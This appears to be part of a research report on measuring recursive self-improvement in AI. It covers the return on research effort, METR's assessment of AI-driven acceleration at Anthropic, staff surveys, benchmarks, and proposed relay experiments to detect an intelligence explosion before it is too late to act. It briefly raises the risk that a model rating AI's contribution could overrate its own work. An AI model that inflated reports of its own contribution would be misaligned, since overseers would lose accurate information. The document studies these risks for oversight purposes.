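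Some sceptics think past data settle the matter against self-improvement. El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, argues that if AI is automating its own progress, each improvement should take less human and computational effort. But by his figures, yearly spending on AI research and development rose from $52 billion in 2020 to a projected $250 billion in 2025. Yearly gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 points in 2025. He concludes that these trends refute the mechanism Good described.

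An intelligence explosion is possible even if each improvement takes more research effort than the last. In Forethought's toy model, the number of papers needed for each doubling rises whether progress explodes or fizzles out. The outcome depends on whether that number rises faster than the number of AIs available to write the papers. If AI did most of the work, the human effort behind each improvement might eventually fall, but the total effort could keep rising.

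The exam scores are also misleading because they cannot exceed 100 per cent. Suppose one model raises the score from 50 to 66.1 per cent and a later one raises it from 88 to 91.6. The first gains 16.1 points and the second only 3.6, but each removes nearly a third of the remaining errors. We would therefore expect gains to shrink near the top of an exam even if AI were improving as fast as before.

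El Louadi's spending figures could even support the opposite conclusion. Spending grew by about 37 per cent a year, or 0.31 in logarithms. If research effort grew at that rate and efficiency tripled every year, the return would be about 3.5. This estimate is not very reliable, because the spending data come from market and investment reports and a dollar buys more computing power each year. But anyone who uses the data to argue for a low return has to explain why the usual formula gives a high one.

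His findings are good evidence for a narrower claim, that self-sustaining acceleration had not begun by late 2025. Until then, people had chosen the research directions and paid for ever larger inputs, and progress still tracked the growth of those inputs. The findings are much weaker evidence about what would happen if AI supplied most of the research effort, because increasing difficulty would prevent an explosion only if each doubling of efficiency took more than twice as much effort as the one before.

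## What do measurements of AI doing AI research show?

Cunningham and colleagues multiply the return on research effort by two other factors: how much a more capable model adds to research effort, and how much more capable a model becomes when developers find better algorithms. Nobody could measure what AI adds to research until companies used it for that purpose, which they have done heavily only since programming agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code appeared in 2025.

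### Once round the loop

Cunningham and colleagues measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines dozens of tests into one score. In Epoch AI's data on past models, doubling the computing power used for training adds about 4.5 points to a model's score. Cunningham and colleagues assume that doubling algorithmic efficiency does the same. A better model is more useful to researchers, so doubling efficiency also increases research effort.

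They set the return on research effort at 1, because efficiency and effort have both roughly tripled each year. Progress then keeps speeding up by itself only if those 4.5 points more than double research effort, so each point has to add about 15 per cent. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching to the newer model had made its research 15 per cent more productive.

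The estimate of the actual figure starts from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released alongside Claude Code in February 2025, when nobody had shown conclusively that AI made engineers faster. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's staff have since estimated that a similar model, Claude Mythos Preview, makes them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is a compound gain of 9 per cent a point. Doubling efficiency would then raise research effort by only about 48 per cent, and the product of the three factors would be 0.56, so on this estimate AI progress is not yet self-sustaining.

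Cunningham and colleagues call the calculation very rough. The estimate that efficiency triples each year dates from 2024. Their figure for research effort leaves out the computing power that companies spend on running AI for research, because no company publishes that amount. The omission may no longer be small, since OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used for internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues consider the 4.5 points the best-measured number, although it depends on the assumption that better algorithms help small and large models equally, which Gundlach and colleagues' results contradict. They write that they have "almost no evidence" on how capability affects research effort.

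The staff estimate is probably too high. It also covers only people's own work, while computing takes about two-thirds of research spending. The table shows what happens if people account for only a third of research effort. It also includes the upper end of a METR survey in which technical workers said AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. The return is 1 in every row.

| Assumption about the gain over 16 points | Extra research effort per point | Product of the three factors |
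|---|---|---|
| Fourfold, counted in full | 9 per cent | 0.56 |
| Twofold, counted in full | 4 per cent | 0.28 |
| Fourfold, on a third of research effort | 3 per cent | 0.19 |
| Needed for self-sustaining acceleration | 15 per cent | 1 |

A higher return would change the answer. Estimates from past progress run from 0.44 to 2.5, and at 2.5 the product in the first row would be 1.4. But the 2.5 estimate assumes that efficiency grows tenfold a year. If training computing power also grows four- to fivefold a year, as it has since 2010, models should gain about 25 points a year. Anthropic's models gained 16 points in more than a year. Threefold growth in efficiency would imply a gain of about 17 points a year, which is much closer to what Anthropic's models achieved.

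The more serious problem is that 9 per cent is an average. If research productivity doubled over the first 12 points and again over the last four, the average would still be 9 per cent, but each of the last four points would have added 19 per cent, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect of each point has been growing, so they don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

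They also suggest a way to estimate the effect without asking staff. According to a 2023 study that they consider out of date, an extra index point is worth about as much as running 15 to 30 per cent more copies of the AI. How much that point adds to total research effort depends on the share of the research budget spent on running AI. If a point is worth 30 per cent more copies, a company would have to spend about half its research budget on running AI to reach the threshold. If it is worth 15 per cent more, even spending the whole budget that way would fall just short. So a company's AI could improve rapidly while the company remained below the threshold, as long as it still spent most of its research budget on staff and experiments.

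The condition leaves out a loop in which better models earn more money and the company spends it on more computing power. Cunningham and colleagues include this loop in a longer version of the condition, where the loops' contributions have to add up to more than 1. If the research loop contributed 0.56, the money loop would have to contribute more than 0.44. They expect the money loop to work more slowly, and calculating its contribution would take five more elasticities.

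### How much of the work AI does

Theories of recursive self-improvement predict that AI progress will accelerate without extra people or computers. Testing them requires measuring that acceleration, and how much research output rises with each gain in AI capability. The figures that companies publish most readily don't measure either of these, because they only give the share of work done by AI. AI can write most of a company's code without saving much time, and saving time doesn't always produce better research. Even if AI improves research for a while, progress may not accelerate indefinitely.

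Anthropic says that Claude writes more than 80 per cent of the code the company adds to its products and systems, and that each engineer added about eight times as many lines a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, people now struggle to review the code fast enough. Suppose a project takes ten weeks, four of them spent programming. If AI writes nearly all the code and makes the programming four times as fast, the project takes seven weeks. If the team then needs an extra week to check the AI's code, the project takes eight weeks, so the team is only 1.25 times as fast as before.

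Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, presents a broader index. It uses a scale that Epoch AI designed, running from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works without any human involvement. At AL4, AI "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. It also reports that more than 90 per cent was at AL3 or above, where AI at least collaborates with people, and none was at AL5.

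Anthropic compiled the index from Slack messages and other internal records, and used its own models to rate the work. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledged the risk of letting AI judge AI's work and the lack of a standard method. A model that overrated its own contribution would inflate the figure. The rapid rise would still be informative if the bias stayed constant, but each new rating model could have a different bias.

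Even an accurate figure of 26 per cent would be compatible with very different gains. If Claude did that share of the existing work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would go 1.35 times as fast. But Anthropic's staff might instead have used Claude for extra tasks that nobody would otherwise have bothered with. If they did the same 74 tasks themselves as before and Claude led 26 new ones, Claude's share would be 26 per cent, but it would not have saved the staff any time.

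In a September post, "Research acceleration", OpenAI said it had reached a milestone: an "automated research intern" that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct the work and choose the research priorities. This claim about the system's abilities doesn't show how much more research OpenAI gets done.

### How much time it saves

Surveys of staff come closer to measuring uplift, the gain in productivity caused by AI, but people are poor judges of it. In a randomised trial in 2025, METR recruited 16 experienced programmers and collected 246 tasks on open-source projects they knew well, then decided at random whether they could use AI for each task. The programmers expected AI to cut their time on the tasks by 24 per cent. It increased their time by 19 per cent, yet afterwards they still believed AI had made them 20 per cent faster.

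The trial tested early 2025 tools on large, familiar projects, where experts have the least to gain from help. METR began a follow-up later that year with newer tools and more programmers. This time AI cut the time needed by an estimated 18 per cent for people from the first trial and 4 per cent for new recruits, although both margins of error included no effect. Many programmers also left out tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. If AI would have helped most with those tasks, the follow-up underestimated its benefit. As AI improves and these measurements matter more, it becomes harder to find people willing to work without it, so this kind of trial may become less reliable.

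The first trial is a good reason to distrust self-reports, but it doesn't show how much to discount them. Staff at Anthropic who used its best internal model in October 2026 estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. That was twice the figure they had given for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. The estimates came from informal Slack polls, and METR treated them as very weak evidence, partly because people had put little effort into their answers.

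Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 argued that Claude Opus 4.6 could not easily take over the work of the company's entry-level researchers. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* explains that Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, because most tests of the model's ability to work independently had become too easy for it. METR (2026) judged that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, given the small sample, the way Anthropic framed the questions, and earlier research showing that people estimate such things badly. Anthropic used this survey to argue that AI was doing too little to be dangerous, but the surveys at the company that others cite to show how much AI is doing have the same weakness.

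### What the work produces

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* concedes that public benchmarks cannot show how much AI speeds up AI development. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, likewise warn that benchmarks may not reflect how far companies have automated their research. The best models now beat people at many optimisation problems, even when the people have 8 to 40 hours, but the models still fail most complex debugging problems. To estimate the gain in research output from these results, researchers would need to know how much of their work resembles each kind of problem.

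METR directly tested the return on spending more on AI by giving agents the task of speeding up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train as quickly as possible. People who had worked on NanoGPT estimated that each 1 per cent improvement cost about $2,500 in human labour. The agents found their first improvements much more cheaply, but then ran out of ideas, and spending beyond a few thousand dollars on a run brought almost no further improvement.

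Cunningham and colleagues compare this to picking the apples that are easiest to reach. If this pattern is typical, a company can't make up for a lack of human ideas by running its agents for longer. But the agents' results came from a single run on one small, heavily studied program that people had already improved in many ways. A newer model might also find harder improvements, and the theory is about improving models rather than running the same one for longer.

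Tests of more open-ended research give mixed results. Cunningham and colleagues cite Si and colleagues (2025), who found that AI's ideas for AI research were rated highly compared with people's. But an idea can be rated highly and still not work. Cunningham and colleagues also cite Trehan and Chopra (2026), who found weaknesses in AI's research judgement and its ability to carry out research, based on only four attempts at autonomous research.

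Choosing what to do next is a large part of research, and there is some evidence that AI is improving at it. Anthropic compared its staff's research decisions with Claude's. Claude models from 2025 beat the staff half the time, and Mythos Preview did so 64 per cent of the time in April 2026. However, Anthropic was evaluating its own models, and it tested decisions separately, whereas a research project needs a long series of them, each depending on the last.

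### Is progress speeding up?

The most direct evidence comes from outside researchers who saw a company's internal data. METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewing staff and examining scores for unreleased models. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times, and METR attributes about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI but is very unsure of that share too.

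METR estimates that scores on Anthropic's version of the capabilities index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, a technical report released with the model in September, had put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more and reported no sustained doubling caused by AI. The card for Haiku 5.5 then gave 1.7. METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models that the public hasn't seen, so the rise from 1.5 to 1.9 within about six weeks doesn't mean that research sped up by that much in those weeks.

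METR's estimate can also be reconciled with the Opus 5.5 card. If progress doubled and AI caused 80 per cent of the increase, progress without AI would have been 1.2 times as fast as before. AI would then have multiplied the rate of progress by about 1.7, less than a doubling.

Research itself may have accelerated more than these figures suggest. METR is confident that the computing power used for training did not start growing faster, so something else must have caused the speed-up. Computing power accounted for nearly 60 per cent of the old rate of progress, based on the growth rates that Cunningham and colleagues use. If that contribution stayed constant while the overall rate doubled, progress from better methods became more than three times as fast.

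That still does not show that the acceleration is self-sustaining. The condition assumes a fixed number of people and computers, but Anthropic's computing power kept growing, which made its models more useful to researchers even without better algorithms. Progress can therefore accelerate even when the product of the three factors is well below 1.

A single jump in productivity could also look like the start of an explosion. Suppose that research effort and efficiency both triple every year, with a return of 1 and no duplicated work. AI then doubles research effort once and adds nothing more. Efficiency at first grows twice as fast as before. After a year it grows only 1.2 times as fast, and after two years 1.06 times, because the easier improvements have already been made. METR found that AI's contribution at Anthropic grew over time, which counts against a single jump, but the year it studied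 was too short to show whether the speed-up would last.

METR's figures allow a rough check on the 9 per cent. AI made the progress that did not come from computing power about 2.3 times as fast, which is around 5 per cent for each of 16 index points. Anthropic's newest models are more than 16 points ahead, which would lower the figure, while duplicated work would raise it. As with the 9 per cent, the most recent points may have added more than the average. METR's findings therefore make a strong feedback loop more plausible but do not put it above the threshold.

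One weakness of the index is that it measures tasks whose results are easy to check, and companies may have improved their models most on those tasks. METR also warns that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the speed-up since then. Recursive self-improvement, though, requires only the abilities used in AI research. Cunningham and colleagues describe a "narrow" acceleration, in which AI gets rapidly better at improving algorithms and much more slowly at everything else. A model that is good only at tasks with easily checked results could cause this kind of acceleration if enough of AI research consists of such tasks.

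METR saw no evidence of major bottlenecks in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop progress in the next 12 months. It is not confident in this conclusion, because its understanding of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment. Outsiders can't examine its reasons, because Anthropic, which had the right to remove non-public information, removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

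Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended this decision in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but said that revealing what drove the speed-up could help others go faster. He agreed that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, but said it was hard to tell by how much.

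METR is not paid for such assessments, although AI companies give it free access to their models. It also criticised its host, Anthropic. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports METR's judgement that the company's public risk report of August "overall understates the level of acceleration". This makes METR a more credible source than Anthropic alone. But METR doesn't provide a second independent estimate to compare with the 9 per cent, because two of the economists behind that figure, including Cunningham, work there.

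### What AI researchers expected

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Eleven worked or had worked at leading AI companies and nine were at universities. Seventeen expected AI to follow roughly the same path, first speeding up programming, then taking over parts of research under human direction, and finally doing whole projects itself. One said a model that is really good at coding is "almost already very good" at AI research.

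They agreed much less about what would follow. Most would discuss an intelligence explosion as the natural result of automating AI research, but they differed over when it might come and how fast it would be. University researchers were more sceptical of explosive growth than company researchers. Company researchers may be better informed because they can see unpublished results, but their careers, and often the value of their shares, also depend on rapid progress. The interviews can't separate these explanations.

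Field and colleagues invited 182 people to take part, and only 25 did. They found some of the people they invited by searching for papers on subjects such as recursive self-improvement, and others through workshops and personal recommendations. Of the 25 participants, 20 named the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI. But the participants were already interested in the subject, so this result doesn't show what AI researchers in general believe.

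The interviews are more useful as a record of predictions. Of the 20 participants who gave a clear view, half expected companies to keep models capable of AI research for their own use, and a fifth expected public release. A year later, METR found that Anthropic had several unreleased models that were more capable than the public ones, and these accounted for much of the measured acceleration.

Forecasts of the speed-up itself were mostly cautious. In a METR study from August 2025, experts gave a median 20 per cent chance that the growth rate of effective computing power (training computing power multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) would triple by 2029. Superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting events, gave it 8 per cent. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (May 2026), Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI forecasting, judged that AI had made researchers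 noticeably more productive but probably not by enough for a large acceleration.

According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR's staff had not expected a substantial acceleration either, and Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026. METR's central estimate of about 2 is well above that, though the bottom of its range meets the top of Greenblatt's. Over the past year, people who expected AI to speed up research quickly have therefore been more accurate than those who expected little change. But a forecaster who expected the product of the three factors to stay below 1 could also have predicted a doubling, as long as companies kept adding computers.

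## Which observations and experiments would be adequate?

Past records leave the dispute open largely because AI companies hired more people, bought more computers and used better models in the same years. Their results therefore don't show how much each input contributed. An experimenter can change one input and hold the others fixed.

Experiments that vary the speed and number of AI agents, which anyone can run, already help with the dispute between Hanson and Yudkowsky over whether faster researchers are worth more than extra ones. *From Grind to Grasp* (Sunehag, 2026) cites an estimate by the philosopher Toby Ord, based on OpenAI's results on a computer security test. To reach the same score as one agent, four agents needed about twice as many tokens (words or parts of words) in total, and sixteen needed about four times as many. If every agent writes at the same speed, four agents finish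 in half the time one agent takes, and sixteen finish in a quarter. One agent running four times as fast would therefore match sixteen agents, so on this test speed was worth more than numbers, as Yudkowsky had argued. But this is one estimate from one test, and AI research involves more waiting for experiments than this test does.

### Changing one input at a time

Researchers have proposed several experiments on the inputs to AI research. In the table, "acceleration" means self-sustaining acceleration.

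| What varies | What stays fixed | What to measure | Result that counts against acceleration | Result that counts against a fizzle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old or new training data, with old or new algorithms | Size of model, final test | Computation saved by each | Nearly all savings come from data that people supplied | Most savings come from algorithms |
| Computing budget, assigned at random | Researchers' skill and time, tasks | Improvements found | Improvements shrink almost in proportion to the budget | Small budgets do nearly as well as large ones |
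| Size of the models trained | The new method | Computation saved at each size | Savings found in small models vanish in large ones | Savings carry over |
| Number of researchers and amount of computing, separately and together | Tasks, time | Rate of progress | Extra researchers are useless without extra computers | Extra researchers help a lot on the same computers |
| AI model each team uses, assigned at random | Staff, computing, time | Research output | Gain per index point is well below the threshold | Gain per index point is above it |

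The data experiment needs only four kinds of training run, one for each combination of old or new data with old or new algorithms. Suppose that reaching a given level of performance takes 100 units of computation with old data and old algorithms, 25 with only the data updated, and 80 with only the algorithms updated. Most of the progress would then have come from data. Existing estimates rely on published papers in which data and algorithms changed together. A large role for data would be evidence against acceleration, but weaker evidence if AI could produce the data itself.

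The experiment on model size is the hardest to carry out. To learn whether a method works at the frontier, someone has to train a frontier model with it, and only a few companies can afford that.

Cunningham and colleagues suggest randomising both researchers and computing, which they acknowledge would be expensive. A cheaper version would use AI agents in place of the human researchers. An even cheaper option would be for companies to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing, or both. Suppose that doubling both would double progress. Answers of 1.26 times for researchers alone and 1.59 times for computing alone would suggest that each can partly replace the other, with computing accounting for two-thirds of the effect. If managers answered that doubling either one alone would achieve almost nothing, that would suggest computing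 is a severe bottleneck. However, managers would be guessing, and their experience of doubling a team would be of little help in predicting what happens when AI multiplies it a thousandfold.

Cunningham and colleagues would also like a randomised trial of extra AI capability. A trial with a few dozen teams could easily miss a gain as small as the threshold of about 15 per cent per index point. A gain would be easier to detect between models eight points apart, since the better one would have to make research about 3.4 times as productive to meet the threshold. But an average over eight points could hide a recent increase in the effect of each point.

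One critic of this approach would rather study what prevents AI from doing complete research jobs, such as its need for many examples. That could help predict when AI will be able to replace researchers, but it would not show whether each improvement would then lead to a larger one.

### What companies could publish

Some of the missing evidence already exists inside AI companies. Cunningham and colleagues say the biggest unknowns are how fast algorithmic efficiency is growing, how companies divide their research spending, and what share of technical advances AI produces.

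Efficiency growth is hard to estimate for models released since 2024 because companies rarely say how much computation they used to train them. In Tadepalli's simulations, learning the true rate of efficiency growth would remove 45 per cent of the uncertainty about an explosion, compared with 24 per cent for the other five inputs combined. The most useful figure for his purpose would be the cost of running a model at a fixed level of performance.

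Spending figures matter because economists weight the growth of each input by its share of the research budget. Suppose that efficiency, staff and experimental computing all triple each year, so that the return is 1. Then suppose that the computing used to run AI for research grows a hundredfold in six months, roughly as OpenAI reported for its internal coding, while efficiency and the other inputs keep growing at the same rate. The measured return falls to 0.93 if this computing averages 1 per cent of research spending over those months, and to 0.73 if it averages 5 per cent. Companies would also have to report prices, because computing, unlike researchers, gets cheaper every year.

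AI's share of technical advances is a more direct measure of research output than its share of code. One public example is the NanoGPT contest, where METR (2026) credits AI agents with four recent contributions as of April 2026. METR considers such contests most useful when the task resembles real AI research, there is a record of how much human effort past progress took, and agents compete under comparable conditions. Even then, AI's share needs to be compared with the total number of advances, since AI may only be replacing people's contributions rather than adding to them.

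Experiments also need to account for cost. METR (2026) proposes measuring an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which people become more cost-effective than AI agents on a given task. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, the best horizons on NanoGPT were in the low thousands of dollars, compared with about $250,000 of human effort on the whole project, though METR had not tested the newest models. If the horizon stays there for several more generations of models, that would be evidence against the idea that companies can replace researchers by spending more on AI. A rise past the cost of whole projects would be evidence against the view that agents only find easy gains.

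### Does each successor find improvement easier?

Sunehag, a researcher at Google DeepMind, proposes a stricter test of recursive self-improvement. Each system in a sequence must help make its successor, and each successor must be able to make a comparable further improvement with less work, or a larger one with the same resources. The tester varies only the generation of the system, keeping the same evaluation method, the same rule for counting work, and the same definition of which people and machines count as part of the system.

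To check that a system helped make its successor, the tester could change part of the system and see whether this alters how the successor is made. Each improvement also has to start from the system that made it. Otherwise a later system might seem better at research only because it can easily reach a level that was difficult for its predecessors.

How testers measure research work can decide the result of the test. In both versions of Forethought's toy model, each doubling of efficiency takes more research papers than the last. But the computing needed for each doubling falls in the version that explodes and rises in the one that fizzles out. The criterion therefore distinguishes the two versions if testers count computing, but not if they count papers.

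Growth can meet the criterion without becoming infinite. If doublings took 2, 1.5, 1.25 and 1.125 months, and so on, each would need less work than the last, but none would take less than a month, so progress would approach one doubling a month.

Sunehag also counts human and machine work separately. Suppose that one improvement takes 1,000 hours of researchers' time and a million hours of computing, and the next takes 500 hours of researchers' time and three million hours of computing. If researchers' time is the bottleneck, the second improvement arrives in half the time, even though it needs three times as much computing. This is real acceleration, but it will end once computing becomes the bottleneck, unless the company keeps buying more. So a fall in human effort alone doesn't refute the sceptics, but it would be strong evidence against them if each improvement took less computing with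 no increase in human effort.

### One design in full

The following experiment would test the central prediction with research teams and AI models that exist today.

1. An outside group writes a set of research tasks and fixes them before anyone starts. Each task is to reduce the computation needed to train some model to a given level.
2. It picks four successive AI models from one company, each about four index points better than the last.
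3. It forms teams of equal size and experience and assigns the models to them at random. Some teams work without AI.
4. Every team gets the same number of weeks and the same computing budget, which covers both experiments and running the AI.
5. In the "common start" part, all teams begin with the same code. This shows how much a better model adds to research.
6. In the "relay" part, each team begins with the code left by a team that used the previous model. A second relay uses the oldest model in every round, which shows how quickly improvements get harder to find.
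7. The group records how much computation each team saves and how much of its budget it needed to match earlier results.

Checking whether gains grow from one model generation to the next isn't enough. Suppose the return on research effort is 1, and a team with a newer model matches the previous team's result using 60 per cent of the budget when both start from the same code. The table shows the efficiency gain in each round of a relay.

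| Round | Oldest model every time | The company's successive models | Models improved only by the relay's own gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 per cent | 20 per cent | 20 per cent |
| 2 | 16.7 per cent | 27.8 per cent | 19.4 per cent |
| 3 | 14.3 per cent | 36.2 per cent | 18.8 per cent |
| 4 | 12.5 per cent | 44.3 per cent | 18.3 per cent |

Gains more than double with the company's models, but the feedback loop is too weak to sustain itself. A 20 per cent gain in efficiency adds about 1.2 index points, while the company's next model is four points better because the company also used more computers and the work of many other people. In the last column, which excludes that outside help, the gains slowly shrink. The product of the three factors in the condition for self-sustaining acceleration is 0.83.

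An experimenter could calculate the last column from the other results, as here, or produce it directly by using each round's discoveries to train the AI for the next round with a fixed amount of computing. Doing this only for the final stages of training would be much cheaper. If gains in that column grew round after round, they would be strong evidence against the view that diminishing returns will stop the process. If the gains shrank, they would be evidence against Yudkowsky's belief that the multiplier is well above 1, at least for AI of that ability. Growth in the middle column alone would refute only the view that better AI doesn't help research.

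### The closest existing study

Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) did something close to the common-start part in *TasteVal*. They gave 20 models released between 2023 and 2026 the same eight unpublished AI research tasks, each with up to 40 hours on one high-end chip. Each model chose the experiments and interpreted the results, while the same AI programmer wrote all the code. At least two human experts also attempted each task, and the best attempt set the standard.

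The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts, so it typically needed less than half as much computing to reach the same score. Among leading models, this multiplier doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and every 3 months after that. But the quality of the models' final results doubled every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. Both findings can be true because a model can reach the experts' level much sooner and then improve little beyond it.

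Since December 2025 the multiplier has doubled with every 4.6 index points, or risen about 15 per cent a point, with a range of 8 to 22 per cent. The central figure is almost exactly the threshold, but this does not show that AI research is on the verge of self-sustaining acceleration. If choosing better experiments only makes computing more productive, and computing is two-thirds of research effort, the figure falls to about 10 per cent. A model's judgement also adds little to a company's research until it is better than that of the people who would otherwise choose the experiments.

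Differences between tasks cause most of the uncertainty, so halving the range would take about 32 tasks instead of eight. At Jaffe and Sherburn's costs, six runs on each task would cost about $54,000 for a model like Opus 5.5, and two experts on each task would cost nearly $600,000. That is affordable, but if the true figure is close to the threshold, even this larger study wouldn't show whether it is above or below it.

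A fair comparison between models holds their tools and running time equal. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) ran seven models three times each on 36 tasks with the same software tools, so that differences in tools would not be mistaken for differences between models. In Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*, where lower scores are better, Claude Fable 5 reached 2,726 and Opus 5 reached 2,920, but Fable 5 had run for 8.7 days and Opus 5 for 2.9. After 24 hours they were nearly level, at 3,010 and 3,045.

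The size of the computing budget also matters. Agents in *ResearchGym* (2026) typically stopped improving after about nine hours, whereas 43 per cent of Fable 5.1's runs in the study by Jaffe and Sherburn were still improving after 30 hours of computing. A short test could therefore miss much of what newer models can do. Jaffe and Sherburn also let models think without limit and did not count that thinking towards the computing budget. *Agentic Data Engineering for LLMs* (2026) recommends fixing a total budget that includes the AI's own thinking, and replacing the final tasks as new generations arrive, since later models may have trained on the old ones. Some tasks should stay the same and be kept secret so that generations can be compared.

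### Scale, narrow gains and ceilings

Results from small experiments may not carry over to frontier models if, as *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* argues, new algorithms have larger effects at larger scales. Researchers can partly address this by testing each discovery on models of several sizes, each about ten times larger than the last, and publishing a forecast for the largest. A company could then test a random sample of the discoveries at full scale. The sample has to be random because the company would otherwise try the most promising ones, which would make small experiments look more reliable than they are.

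Gains may also be limited to certain kinds of task. Jaffe and Sherburn's tasks came with a quick, accurate score, which real research often lacks. When they hid the scoring method on four tasks, two models' multipliers fell by roughly half, though with so few tasks the drop could be due to chance. They also had an AI classify 540 of the models' final submissions. It judged that none contained a newly invented component, but the same was true of the human submissions.

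Experimenters could test whether gains are narrow by training models with the new methods and comparing their scores on tasks with easily checked answers and tasks without them. Suppose each doubling of efficiency added four points on the easily checked tasks, while successive doublings added two points, one point and then half a point on the others. This would suggest the narrow acceleration that Cunningham and colleagues describe. It would support Good's argument as a claim about AI research, but count against the stronger claim that the result would be overwhelming power.

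A loop that passes the threshold can still stall, a result Cunningham and colleagues call a "growth spurt". Suppose training a model takes 200 hours, 100 for each of two necessary steps, and AI can improve only one of them. If AI halves that step's time in each round, the total falls to 150, 125 and then 112.5 hours. Training speeds up by 33 per cent in the first round, 20 per cent in the second and 11 per cent in the third, even though the step AI works on doubles in speed every time. Some steps also have a limit on how much they can improve. For example, software that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double its speed.

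Testers can look for such ceilings by reporting the gain from each component separately and the share of the total resources still needed. They should be most suspicious of rapid gains in work that is easy to check, such as making a finished model run faster. If the slow components also start to improve, a stall becomes less likely.

### Interested parties and late evidence

Companies may exaggerate AI's contribution to impress investors or play it down to avoid regulation. Tadepalli notes that Anthropic divided its AI research into 378 kinds of task and rated how far AI had automated each one, but published only overall shares. Outsiders can't re-rate the tasks or use them to test a different model of progress. It would be better for outside examiners to choose the measures before seeing any results, check a random sample of the records, and publish the figures whether or not the company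 likes them. Companies could protect their methods by reporting growth rates and spending shares instead of technical details. Independent studies have a similar problem on a smaller scale. Jaffe and Sherburn keep their tasks secret so that models can't train on them, which makes their work harder to check.

The most convincing evidence of a real explosion may also come too late to act on. In the version of Forethought's toy model that explodes, the first three doublings take 4.6 months and the whole series takes eight. If observers needed three doublings to recognise the pattern and another 11 weeks to confirm it, as long as METR spent at Anthropic, they would have less than a month left before the series ended.

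Testers can gain time by measuring the parts of the loop before AI does most of the research. They could repeat the relay with each new model, publish the estimated product of the three factors, and agree in advance how high it may rise before companies should slow down. A steady rise from 0.6 to 0.8 would give useful warning, but if the product jumped from 0.8 to 1.2 in one model generation, acceleration could begin before the next round of tests finished.
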